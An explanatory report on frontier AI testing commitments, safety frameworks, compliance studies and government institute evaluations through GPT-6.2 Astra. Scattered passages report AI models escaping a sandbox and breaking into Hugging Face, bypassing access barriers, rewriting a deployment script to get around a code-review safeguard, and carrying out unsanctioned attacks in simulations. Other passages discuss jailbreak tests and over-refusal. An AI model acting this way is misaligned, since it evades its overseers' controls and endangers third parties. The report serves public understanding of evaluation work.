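# Testing commitments by frontier AI developers and the role of government testing institutes

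## What it means to test an AI model before and after release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that build these models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Since 2023, the leading companies have also publicly promised to run such tests and to let governments run their own, and Britain and the United States have founded institutes to carry out the government tests. Pre-deployment testing takes place before a model reaches customers or the public, while post-deployment testing examines the model, or the protections around it, after release.

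### From training to public release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a useful example because the company described most of the steps. OpenAI first trained the model on more than 100,000 processors at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Training sets a model's parameters, or weights, the long list of numbers that determines how it responds. Developers save copies of the model during training, and testers can start on those. Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes an ideal schedule that includes a test whenever a model in training overtakes the previous best.

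On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that internal tests of its unreleased model Astra could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. The term comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Further tests had resolved this uncertainty by 1 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model could find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

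Employees use a new model before any customer does, often as an agent, meaning a model connected to tools that carries out many steps on its own. An agent inside the company can do damage even if no user is malicious. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate a model during testing, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the controls that followed. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, including its test results.) Astra had to pass a set of behavioural tests before internal use, and then go through a period of restricted use before more employees could have it as a coding agent. The company also paused the training of new models for two weeks, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed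 Astra by some weeks.

OpenAI then released the model to a limited group of users, including the US government and companies in a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. It promised the model to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers "in the coming days". Some models stop at this stage. Anthropic decided not to make its Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because of a large jump in its abilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

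Testing continues after a model's public release. By 22 September OpenAI had run updated versions of several behavioural tests on Astra. On 1 December UK AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports results from a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers measure hacking ability. Further testing is worthwhile because a model can show abilities that nobody saw before release if its developer connects it to web search or lets customers train it further, or if outsiders discover better ways of using it.

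This staging assumes that the developer keeps the weights to itself. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. UK AISI also tests some open-weight models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but if it finds a danger after release, it is too late for the developer to restrict access.

### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do. OpenAI tested Astra on 322 questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem with viruses and lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning threshold at 31%, about the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78%. Because the questions are written, the test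 is only an indirect measure of whether the model could help a novice in the laboratory.

Refusals make such figures harder to interpret, because a model that declines to answer gets the same mark as one that lacks the knowledge. OpenAI therefore also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. This raised Astra's score on the virology questions to 63.11%, which did not change the verdict. The verdict did change on a different set of 60 questions about hands-on know-how, where the adjustment raised the score from 63.33% to 90%, above the warning line of 80%.

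Those refusals are part of the model's safeguards, the protections that stop it from helping with harmful requests. Developers train some safeguards into the model and build others around it, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs or outputs and block harmful ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Testers check safeguards largely by trying jailbreaks.

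OpenAI tested its model Astra on prompts that other AI models had written to jailbreak its earlier models. Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8%. On hacking prompts, the figures were 91.5% and 59.0%. The comparison favors Astra because the prompts were designed to jailbreak older models. However, half of them came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes Astra's results more credible.

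A high refusal rate also protects less than it seems to, because attackers can try again. If a model had an independent 91.5% chance of refusing each hacking prompt, it would refuse ten in a row only about 41% of the time (0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.41). OpenAI ran a harsher test, in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Both tests were run without the classifiers, so a real attacker would face further layers of protection. Safeguards can also block harmless requests. In SecureBio's testing, a protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

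An alignment test examines how a model behaves when it acts on its own. In one OpenAI test, the model hits a barrier partway through a simulated office task, such as an error message denying it access. The model should respect the barrier, but GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI wrote the test after Astra's training had ended, so Astra cannot have trained on it. The stakes in the scenarios were mostly low.

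In another alignment test, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' sessions with coding agents, had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the final step with simulated tools, and used an automated monitor to flag misconduct. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged case, a user wanted to deploy emergency changes from unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed only the main version of the code to be deployed, and Astra rewrote the script to make an exception. Capability tests would not have caught this because they measure skill, which Astra did not lack.

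### What a success and a failure prove

A model that completes a task in testing can do at least that much, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester did not bring it out. Elicitation is the effort a tester makes, with prompts, tools and computing time, to bring out all a model can do. However much effort the tester makes, the resulting score is only a lower bound on the best score anyone could get from the model on the same tasks, so a low score does not rule out a much higher one.

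The gap between S(e) and C can be large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. When other researchers gave it better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and feeds results back to it, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. In a newer case, OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a widely used web browser, with up to 64 subordinate agents and no human hints. It first succeeded after 29 hours, against a version that lacked some protections, and broke the official release after 12 more, so a test limited to one day would have recorded a failure.

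OpenAI calls its own test results a lower bound on what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart argue that current methods cannot establish an upper bound. They make a partial exception for misuse by people, because testers then need to find only what an attacker could get out of the model, and they can give themselves advantages that attackers lack. OpenAI did something similar when it asked Astra to predict how small changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40, below a provisional warning line of 0.60, and a "helpful-only" version, without the usual refusals, scored 0.35. Refusals therefore probably did not hold the score down, so the low score deserves more weight than it would without that comparison. The exception is weaker when the attacker is a state with large resources, and it does not cover a model that acts on its own, which might use abilities no tester had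 found.

Testers also need to check how a model succeeded. Astra got full marks on a benchmark of 41 past flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. In one task, it could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it broke in using a different published flaw that it recalled. The break-in was real, but it is weaker evidence that Astra can exploit flaws nobody has described yet. For that reason, OpenAI also built a test set from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cut-off, and Astra did far better than its predecessor on those as well.

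A single working jailbreak proves that a model's safeguards have a hole, and a single act of sabotage in an alignment test proves that the model will sometimes commit sabotage. A clean record proves much less, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

### Who tests, and on what terms

The company that built a model does most of the testing. For Astra, OpenAI also brought in outside testers: SecureBio for biology, the security firm Irregular for hacking, Apollo Research for deception and sabotage, and four private organisations that looked for jailbreaks. UK AISI tested it for the British government. Outside testers' access varies widely, from roughly what a customer gets to the model's raw written reasoning.

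The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives independence as its first reason for the state to test AI models itself. Most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies, under commercial pressure, and nobody outside could verify the results. A second tester can also add to a developer's findings, as happened with Astra. OpenAI's own tests found it better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute ran simulated hacking exercises before the release, with the classifiers off, and its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports more unauthorised attacks from Astra than from its predecessors. Both findings can be true because the situations differed, but OpenAI's tests alone would have given a more favourable impression of the model.

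Governments also have reason to run their own tests because checking whether a model helps with weapons or state-level hacking requires knowledge they do not share, including what hostile states can already do. UK AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its defence science agencies, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Testing also helps governments prepare. The 2023 paper gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. A ministry that has seen a new model's hacking scores can warn hospitals and banks before attackers have a similar tool.

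According to the same paper, the institute is not a regulator, does not declare any system "safe", and is not responsible for release decisions. Its access to models depends on voluntary commitments, which no law obliges a company to make or keep. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that UK AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month. The institute still had some access after that, since its December results cover OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

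A company also does not have to wait for test results before releasing a model. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that quick automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and that the deepest assessments take several weeks. Apollo Research had access to Astra for three days. AISI was still running follow-up experiments on its attack findings when OpenAI published the system card and began the release.

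A company does not have to act on what testers find. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of its own test results, but it did so under a policy that it had written and could change. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic rolled back that commitment in February 2026, arguing that pausing while other developers continued could make the world less safe.

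## The companies' public promises since 2023 and how they were kept

In the summer of 2023, neither the United States nor Britain had a law requiring companies to test frontier models before selling them, so their governments asked for promises. They obtained three sets: at the White House in July 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England that November, and at a follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024.

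### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments, beginning with red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as a malicious user would. The companies promised that both their own staff and outside experts would red-team every major public release, looking in particular at weapons, hacking, the control of physical equipment, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias. They also promised bounties or prizes for outsiders who report weaknesses after release, and a public report on every significant new model, including its safety tests. They promised governments only to "work toward information sharing", which falls well short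 of giving them models to test.

These promises covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. Taken literally, this wording exempted a company's new flagship if it was less powerful than a rival's existing model. When the eight companies joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model, so the promises covered those flagships too. Under either wording, a company could still release a smaller model without testing it, even if its safeguards were worse.

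*Safety Testing* (2023) is the UK government's summary, as chair, of what the participants at Bletchley Park had agreed. These were the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, together with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. They acknowledged that developers must rigorously assess new models "before and after they are deployed". Governments recognised that they had a growing role in seeing that outsiders test the models developed in their countries. In its press release, the UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models are safe. The companies recognised the importance of collaborating with governments on testing, but none of them undertook in the statement to give a named body access to a named model.

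The Seoul commitments are more specific. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories, including all seven of the original White House group, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The policy archive AGORA keeps a copy of the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and monitor how close the models came. If a company could not keep a model's risk below the threshold, it promised "in the extreme" not to develop or deploy the model at all.

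The Seoul text also qualifies government access with the words "as appropriate". Companies should consider the results of outside tests, including tests by their home governments (those of the countries where they are headquartered), and share with those governments information that is too sensitive to publish. Britain co-hosted the summit, but its institute gained no right of its own to test American models. The US government would have to deem the institute an appropriate body, and even then the company would only be expected to consider its results.

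| Left open | White House, 2023 | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above the industry frontier (July) or the company's own best (September) | The "next generation", without a definition | Those that match or exceed the most advanced models |
| How long before release? | No period | No period | No period |
| Who judges the results? | The company, by default | Nobody named | The company, with outside input "as appropriate" |
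| What follows a bad result? | Publication, but no duty to delay | Nothing specified | No development or deployment if the company cannot keep the risk below its own threshold |

Of the three sets of commitments, only the Seoul commitments specify a consequence for a bad test result. But the company chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A signatory could therefore release a model that most outside experts considered dangerous and still keep its commitments, as long as its own assessment found the remaining risk acceptable.

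### Frontier safety frameworks and their if-then rules

The sixteen Seoul signatories also promised to each publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic had already published the first such document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed with similar ones. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that such policies call for tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities, usually before deployment, during training and after deployment. The policies also set conditions under which the developer halts.

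*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counts twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes Magic, which was not among the original sixteen. By that count, at least five of the sixteen therefore still had no framework.

The core of a framework is a rule that if a model can do X, the company does Y. Such a rule is appealing because a company only has to agree on what it would do if a test showed a particular ability, and can do so without agreeing today on how dangerous future models will be. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains such a rule for chemical and biological weapons.

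If a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results, Anthropic must apply what it calls its ASL-3 protections (ASL stands for AI Safety Level). These include classifiers at least as robust as the company's first generation, and controls on which trusted users may work without them. Anthropic must also keep looking for jailbreaks, through red-teaming, bounties and intelligence about attackers, and maintain a set of security measures. The policy also sets a standard for every developer whose model reaches this point. The developer should have a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the model or by stealing its weights.

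To apply the rule, Anthropic first tests its models' biological knowledge. In its explanation of the 2026 revision, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, though passing does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models come out before such studies finish. As a precaution, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections for the relevant models in May 2025 without having established that they had crossed the threshold.

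So the rule changed what the company did. An outsider would still struggle to check whether the company followed it, since "significantly help" has no numerical threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) criticised Anthropic's earlier framework on this point. The company kept a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would call for stronger protections, but shared it only with selected organisations.

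Anthropic has tried to quantify a different threshold, for models that automate AI research. One way to cross it is to double the rate of AI progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain (3 × 3 = 9). Doubling the rate would fit two normal years of progress into one, so the gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9 = 81) rather than 18-fold. The doubling counts only if progress is at least twice as fast as both the rate the company would have expected and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the increase.

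Although this rule includes a number, applying it requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other sources of progress decline so much that the overall rate does not rise. Anthropic explained that steady progress does not suggest a runaway acceleration, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

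### Two studies of compliance

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether the company does external red-teaming. Companies got a point for each indicator they met, judged by their own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest.

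The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, ahead of Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%), and Apple came last with 13.3%. Results were poor on the points closest to testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming in all the risk areas that the commitments list. They were also the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with the government, which they got for their agreements with the US testing centre. But all sixteen companies got a point for joining a forum for sharing information, simply because they belonged to a consortium that the centre had set up.

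Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The 17% figure fits the company scores, since three companies met two of the three indicators and two others must have met one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48. If the gap is real, it is serious, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without its classifiers.

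A score of zero is weak evidence that a company broke a promise, because the study measures what companies disclosed. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, they had never promised to publish evidence, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Some scores are also generous. Companies averaged 92.2% for marking AI-generated images and sound, but half of them made no models that produce either and got the points automatically. Meta got its point for protecting children because it had partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

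The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had had more than fifteen months to publish their evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fitted the first group's business better. If so, companies would have done much of what earned them points without making any promise. The researchers recommended that companies publish a report within six months of making such commitments, explaining what they had changed because of them.

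Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. These scores are compatible with OpenAI's 83.3% in the other study because Wang and colleagues assessed whether a company had shown that it did what it promised, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how much it had promised.

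Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that comparing AI companies with nuclear operators may seem harsh, since the nuclear industry has had decades to develop its methods. They offer a fairer comparison, with what AI companies already do. A company that adopted the best existing practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, meaning who decides and who checks the decision, where the combined best practice scored 75% and the median was 20%. The usual excuse that the science is young is also weakest here, because a company can appoint a risk officer or involve its internal auditors without a breakthrough in testing. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

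The frameworks fail as promises because their wording is often too vague for a reader to tell whether a company has broken them. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

The study grades only documents, so a company might behave better or worse than its framework suggests. The criteria follow an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study, and other experts might weight them differently. Anthropic received the top mark for a policy that it later replaced, in February 2026.

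### Documented lapses

The first dispute was over government access. Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* relayed a Politico report from late April 2024 that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to open their models to testing before release, but three of them had not yet given the British institute that access. The published Bletchley statement contains no such agreement, so the public cannot establish which models the four had in mind or when they had to hand them over. Because the promise was so imprecise, it was easy to make and nobody could prove that a company had broken it.

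Some lapses are known only because the company reported them. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had missed the letter of its policy in the first year. It had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It had replaced the specified placeholder tasks in its tests of autonomous behaviour without updating the policy. Some tests omitted basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the required safety margin, which was meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from danger.

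Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk. That is surely true of the three-day delay, but weak elicitation is more serious. The company then extended the interval between tests to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. It argued that the short interval had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin reliably. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic had failed to meet the rules and then decided for itself that they were too strict.

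The best-known case is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available to the public in March 2025 without a safety report. A short report followed about three weeks later, in mid-April. Google told critics that the March version was an experimental release, that it had tested the model, and that it would publish the report when the model became generally available.

The delay mattered because of the model's abilities. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* quotes Google's finding, in its report on the preview version, that the model had "passed our early warning alert threshold" in cyberattack tests. The promised reports were meant to make this kind of finding public, but people were using the model before they could read about it. The early warning threshold is not the danger line itself, and crossing it does not show that Google should have withheld the model.

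Whether Google broke its promise depends on how one reads the White House text, in which companies promised reports for "all new significant model public releases". The text sets no deadline and does not mention experimental versions. Google's defence is consistent with that wording but fits the promise's purpose poorly, because a model gives an attacker the same help whether or not the company calls it experimental. If that label were enough to postpone a report, any company could choose when its promise began to apply.

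### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February, removed that commitment.

The promise had always allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless competitor were about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception considerably by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the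 work on version 3.0, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company could always revise the policy, though readers easily got the impression that it had bound itself.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do, so if one stops while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that stopped loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," as quoted by Futurism.

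Anthropic also said that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, as with the biology tests, and that an ambiguous result persuades neither governments nor rivals to act. It said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards the old policy pointed towards might be impossible for one company. It cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers a very burdensome duty, the company has a motive not to declare it. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) contains a similar warning that AI companies in general might underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below their thresholds.

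In place of the old promise, Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do, such as maintaining the ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not regard as binding. Every three to six months, it also publishes a report on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. External review of these reports is mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

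Anthropic still promises, in an appendix to its policy, to delay in two situations. The first is when it is clearly ahead and cannot yet make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make such a case and its own protections fall short of theirs. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those past the threshold for automating AI research, so a model that crossed only the biological weapons threshold would trigger neither. Anthropic has not promised to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation it gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. It clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it would have had that freedom without a policy.

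Critics such as Williams and Freund argue that a company without a pause promise is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They say the old promise made such a release embarrassing, and a real pause would have been a believable sign of serious danger because it would have hurt the company. A report that finds the risk too high but justifies the release anyway would cause less alarm. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding comparable reports. They add that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic argues, the company should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

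Even so, they ended up more favourable than they began. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, so leaving the promise in place would have meant invoking the exit clause when the time came, and given the company an incentive to play down the risk. They preferred an honest change of policy to a promise the company would not keep. No existing safeguard became weaker, and no other company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

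This defence is persuasive about candour, but it does not show that little was lost. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and need a reason to relax them, whereas it now starts from a lower level and needs a reason to go higher. For example, the old policy treated RAND's Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop states from stealing model weights, as a future requirement. The new policy makes it a recommendation to the industry.

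### Do voluntary promises prepare the way for law?

From the start, governments presented the promises as a step toward binding rules. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes them as a "bridge to government action". President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI built on them, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). At the Seoul summit, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the new commitments but said regulation would have to accompany them.

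A California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a law with similar aims, and signatories to the EU's code of practice also agree to produce a framework. Lawmakers could require these documents partly because companies had already shown they could write them.

A trial period also shows which rules work. A law based on Anthropic's first policy would have made the three-month test cycle and the sixfold safety margin mandatory, and the company dropped both within thirteen months. But Anthropic's experience with the ASL-3 protections showed that a developer can run classifiers against biological misuse at a reasonable cost. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their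 tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

The opposing argument is that competition weakens promises before any law takes effect. A safeguard takes time and money, and a rival without it gets ahead. Stelling and colleagues found several frameworks that measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released. If each company may relax its safeguards because another has, the standard can fall gradually without anyone deciding to lower it. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Law was not a reliable substitute for the promises either. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order, while the voluntary commitments formally remained.

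Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI and rates the companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest design, though also the one that governs the most capable systems. The ratings are one analyst's judgement. Rost cautions that the sample cannot show whether oversight is poor because the models are so capable or because the companies designed the rules for themselves.

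The record partly supports both arguments. Companies have mostly kept their promises to publish something, if sometimes late, and several of these promises have become law. They are easy to keep, and a company gains little competitive advantage by breaking them. The promise to stop was harder to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it before any test result had required the company to act on it. Competition does not rule out restraint altogether, since OpenAI delayed Astra, but it did so after its own models had broken into Hugging Face. The voluntary period has therefore been a useful rehearsal for disclosure rules, but it has produced hardly any evidence about how a rule requiring a company to hold back a model would work.

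Laws that let a state fine a developer for violating its own framework also give the developer a reason to write one that is hard to violate. Phrases like "may consider" already make frameworks hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so its more ambitious goals are in a policy it can still change on its own.

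## Government tests of new models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-6.2 Astra

By February 2024, UK AISI had begun testing models before their release, and that April it agreed to test models jointly with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the standards agency NIST. The two institutes published their first joint report, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024, and a second, on OpenAI's o1, on 18 December. Both models are long out of date, but the Sonnet report describes almost step by step what a government test involves.

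### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) examined the model in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and they worked together on methods and interpreting the findings. They had access for a limited period before the model's release on 22 October. Before running the full set of tests, staff tried them on practice tasks, read the records for faults, and adjusted the prompts and tools. Some faults remained. UK AISI had to repair a programming tool that kept timing out, and it counted as correct some answers that the model had found but formatted wrongly.

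In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. Software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed an action. The software then carried out the action on an isolated virtual computer and added the result to the next prompt. This continued until the model finished or reached the step limit.

The institutes ran many of the same tests on up to three models that were already public: the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. This comparison helps show what a release would add to the tools attackers already have. The institutes had tuned their agents mainly for the two versions of Sonnet, which probably favored the new model. They preferred to err in that direction because they did not want to miss a dangerous jump in ability.

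| Test | Institute | Tasks | What the score measures | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, technical non-expert level | UK | 29 | Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts | 90% | 82% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK | 14 | Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts | 36% | 29% |
| Hacking, competition challenges | US | 40 | Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts | 32.5% | 35% |
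| Improving machine-learning models | US | 9 | Average improvement, where the best human result is 100% | 57% | 46% |
| Software engineering | UK | 6 families of tasks | Average success rate | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 6 families of tasks | Average success rate | 47% | 35% |

The hacking tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden string of characters, the "flag". A computer can mark these tasks. Counting a task as solved after one success in ten attempts makes sense here because an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked and, if not, try again.

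Most of the differences in the table are small compared with the uncertainty. At apprentice level (one to three years of professional experience), the seven-point lead comes from a single task, 5 of 14 against 4 of 14. The institutes expressed uncertainty as a standard error, which is the spread of scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. On the 40 competition challenges, Sonnet succeeded in 26.5% of attempts, with a standard error of 6.6 points (a spread of about 42 points, divided by √40). The score for o1-preview was 25.8%, so the gap was about a tenth of the standard error. Halving the standard error would have taken four times as many challenges.

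Even the eleven-point lead in improving machine-learning models was not statistically significant, because it was based on nine tasks. The report's summary lists the best comparison model at 48%, which would make the lead smaller. On one of the nine tasks, speeding up a language model, Sonnet scored about 10%, compared with 47% for its predecessor.

Two further findings show Sonnet's limits as a hacker more clearly than the averages do. The competition organisers had recorded how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, and Sonnet solved none that had taken longer than 75 minutes. UK AISI also gave the model help on three tasks it had failed, to see how much it was missing. On one apprentice-level task, the testers supplied the right strategy and the skeleton of the program, and Sonnet still could not write a working attack, which is stronger evidence of inability than a failure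 without help.

In biology, US AISI tested Sonnet on 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research tasks such as reading DNA sequences and troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The questions concerned ordinary research, not weapons. Sonnet scored well below human experts on three of the five question sets and about level with them on reading tables. It scored slightly above them on DNA and protein sequences when it had specialised software, but well below them without it. UK AISI did its own biology testing but did not publish the findings.

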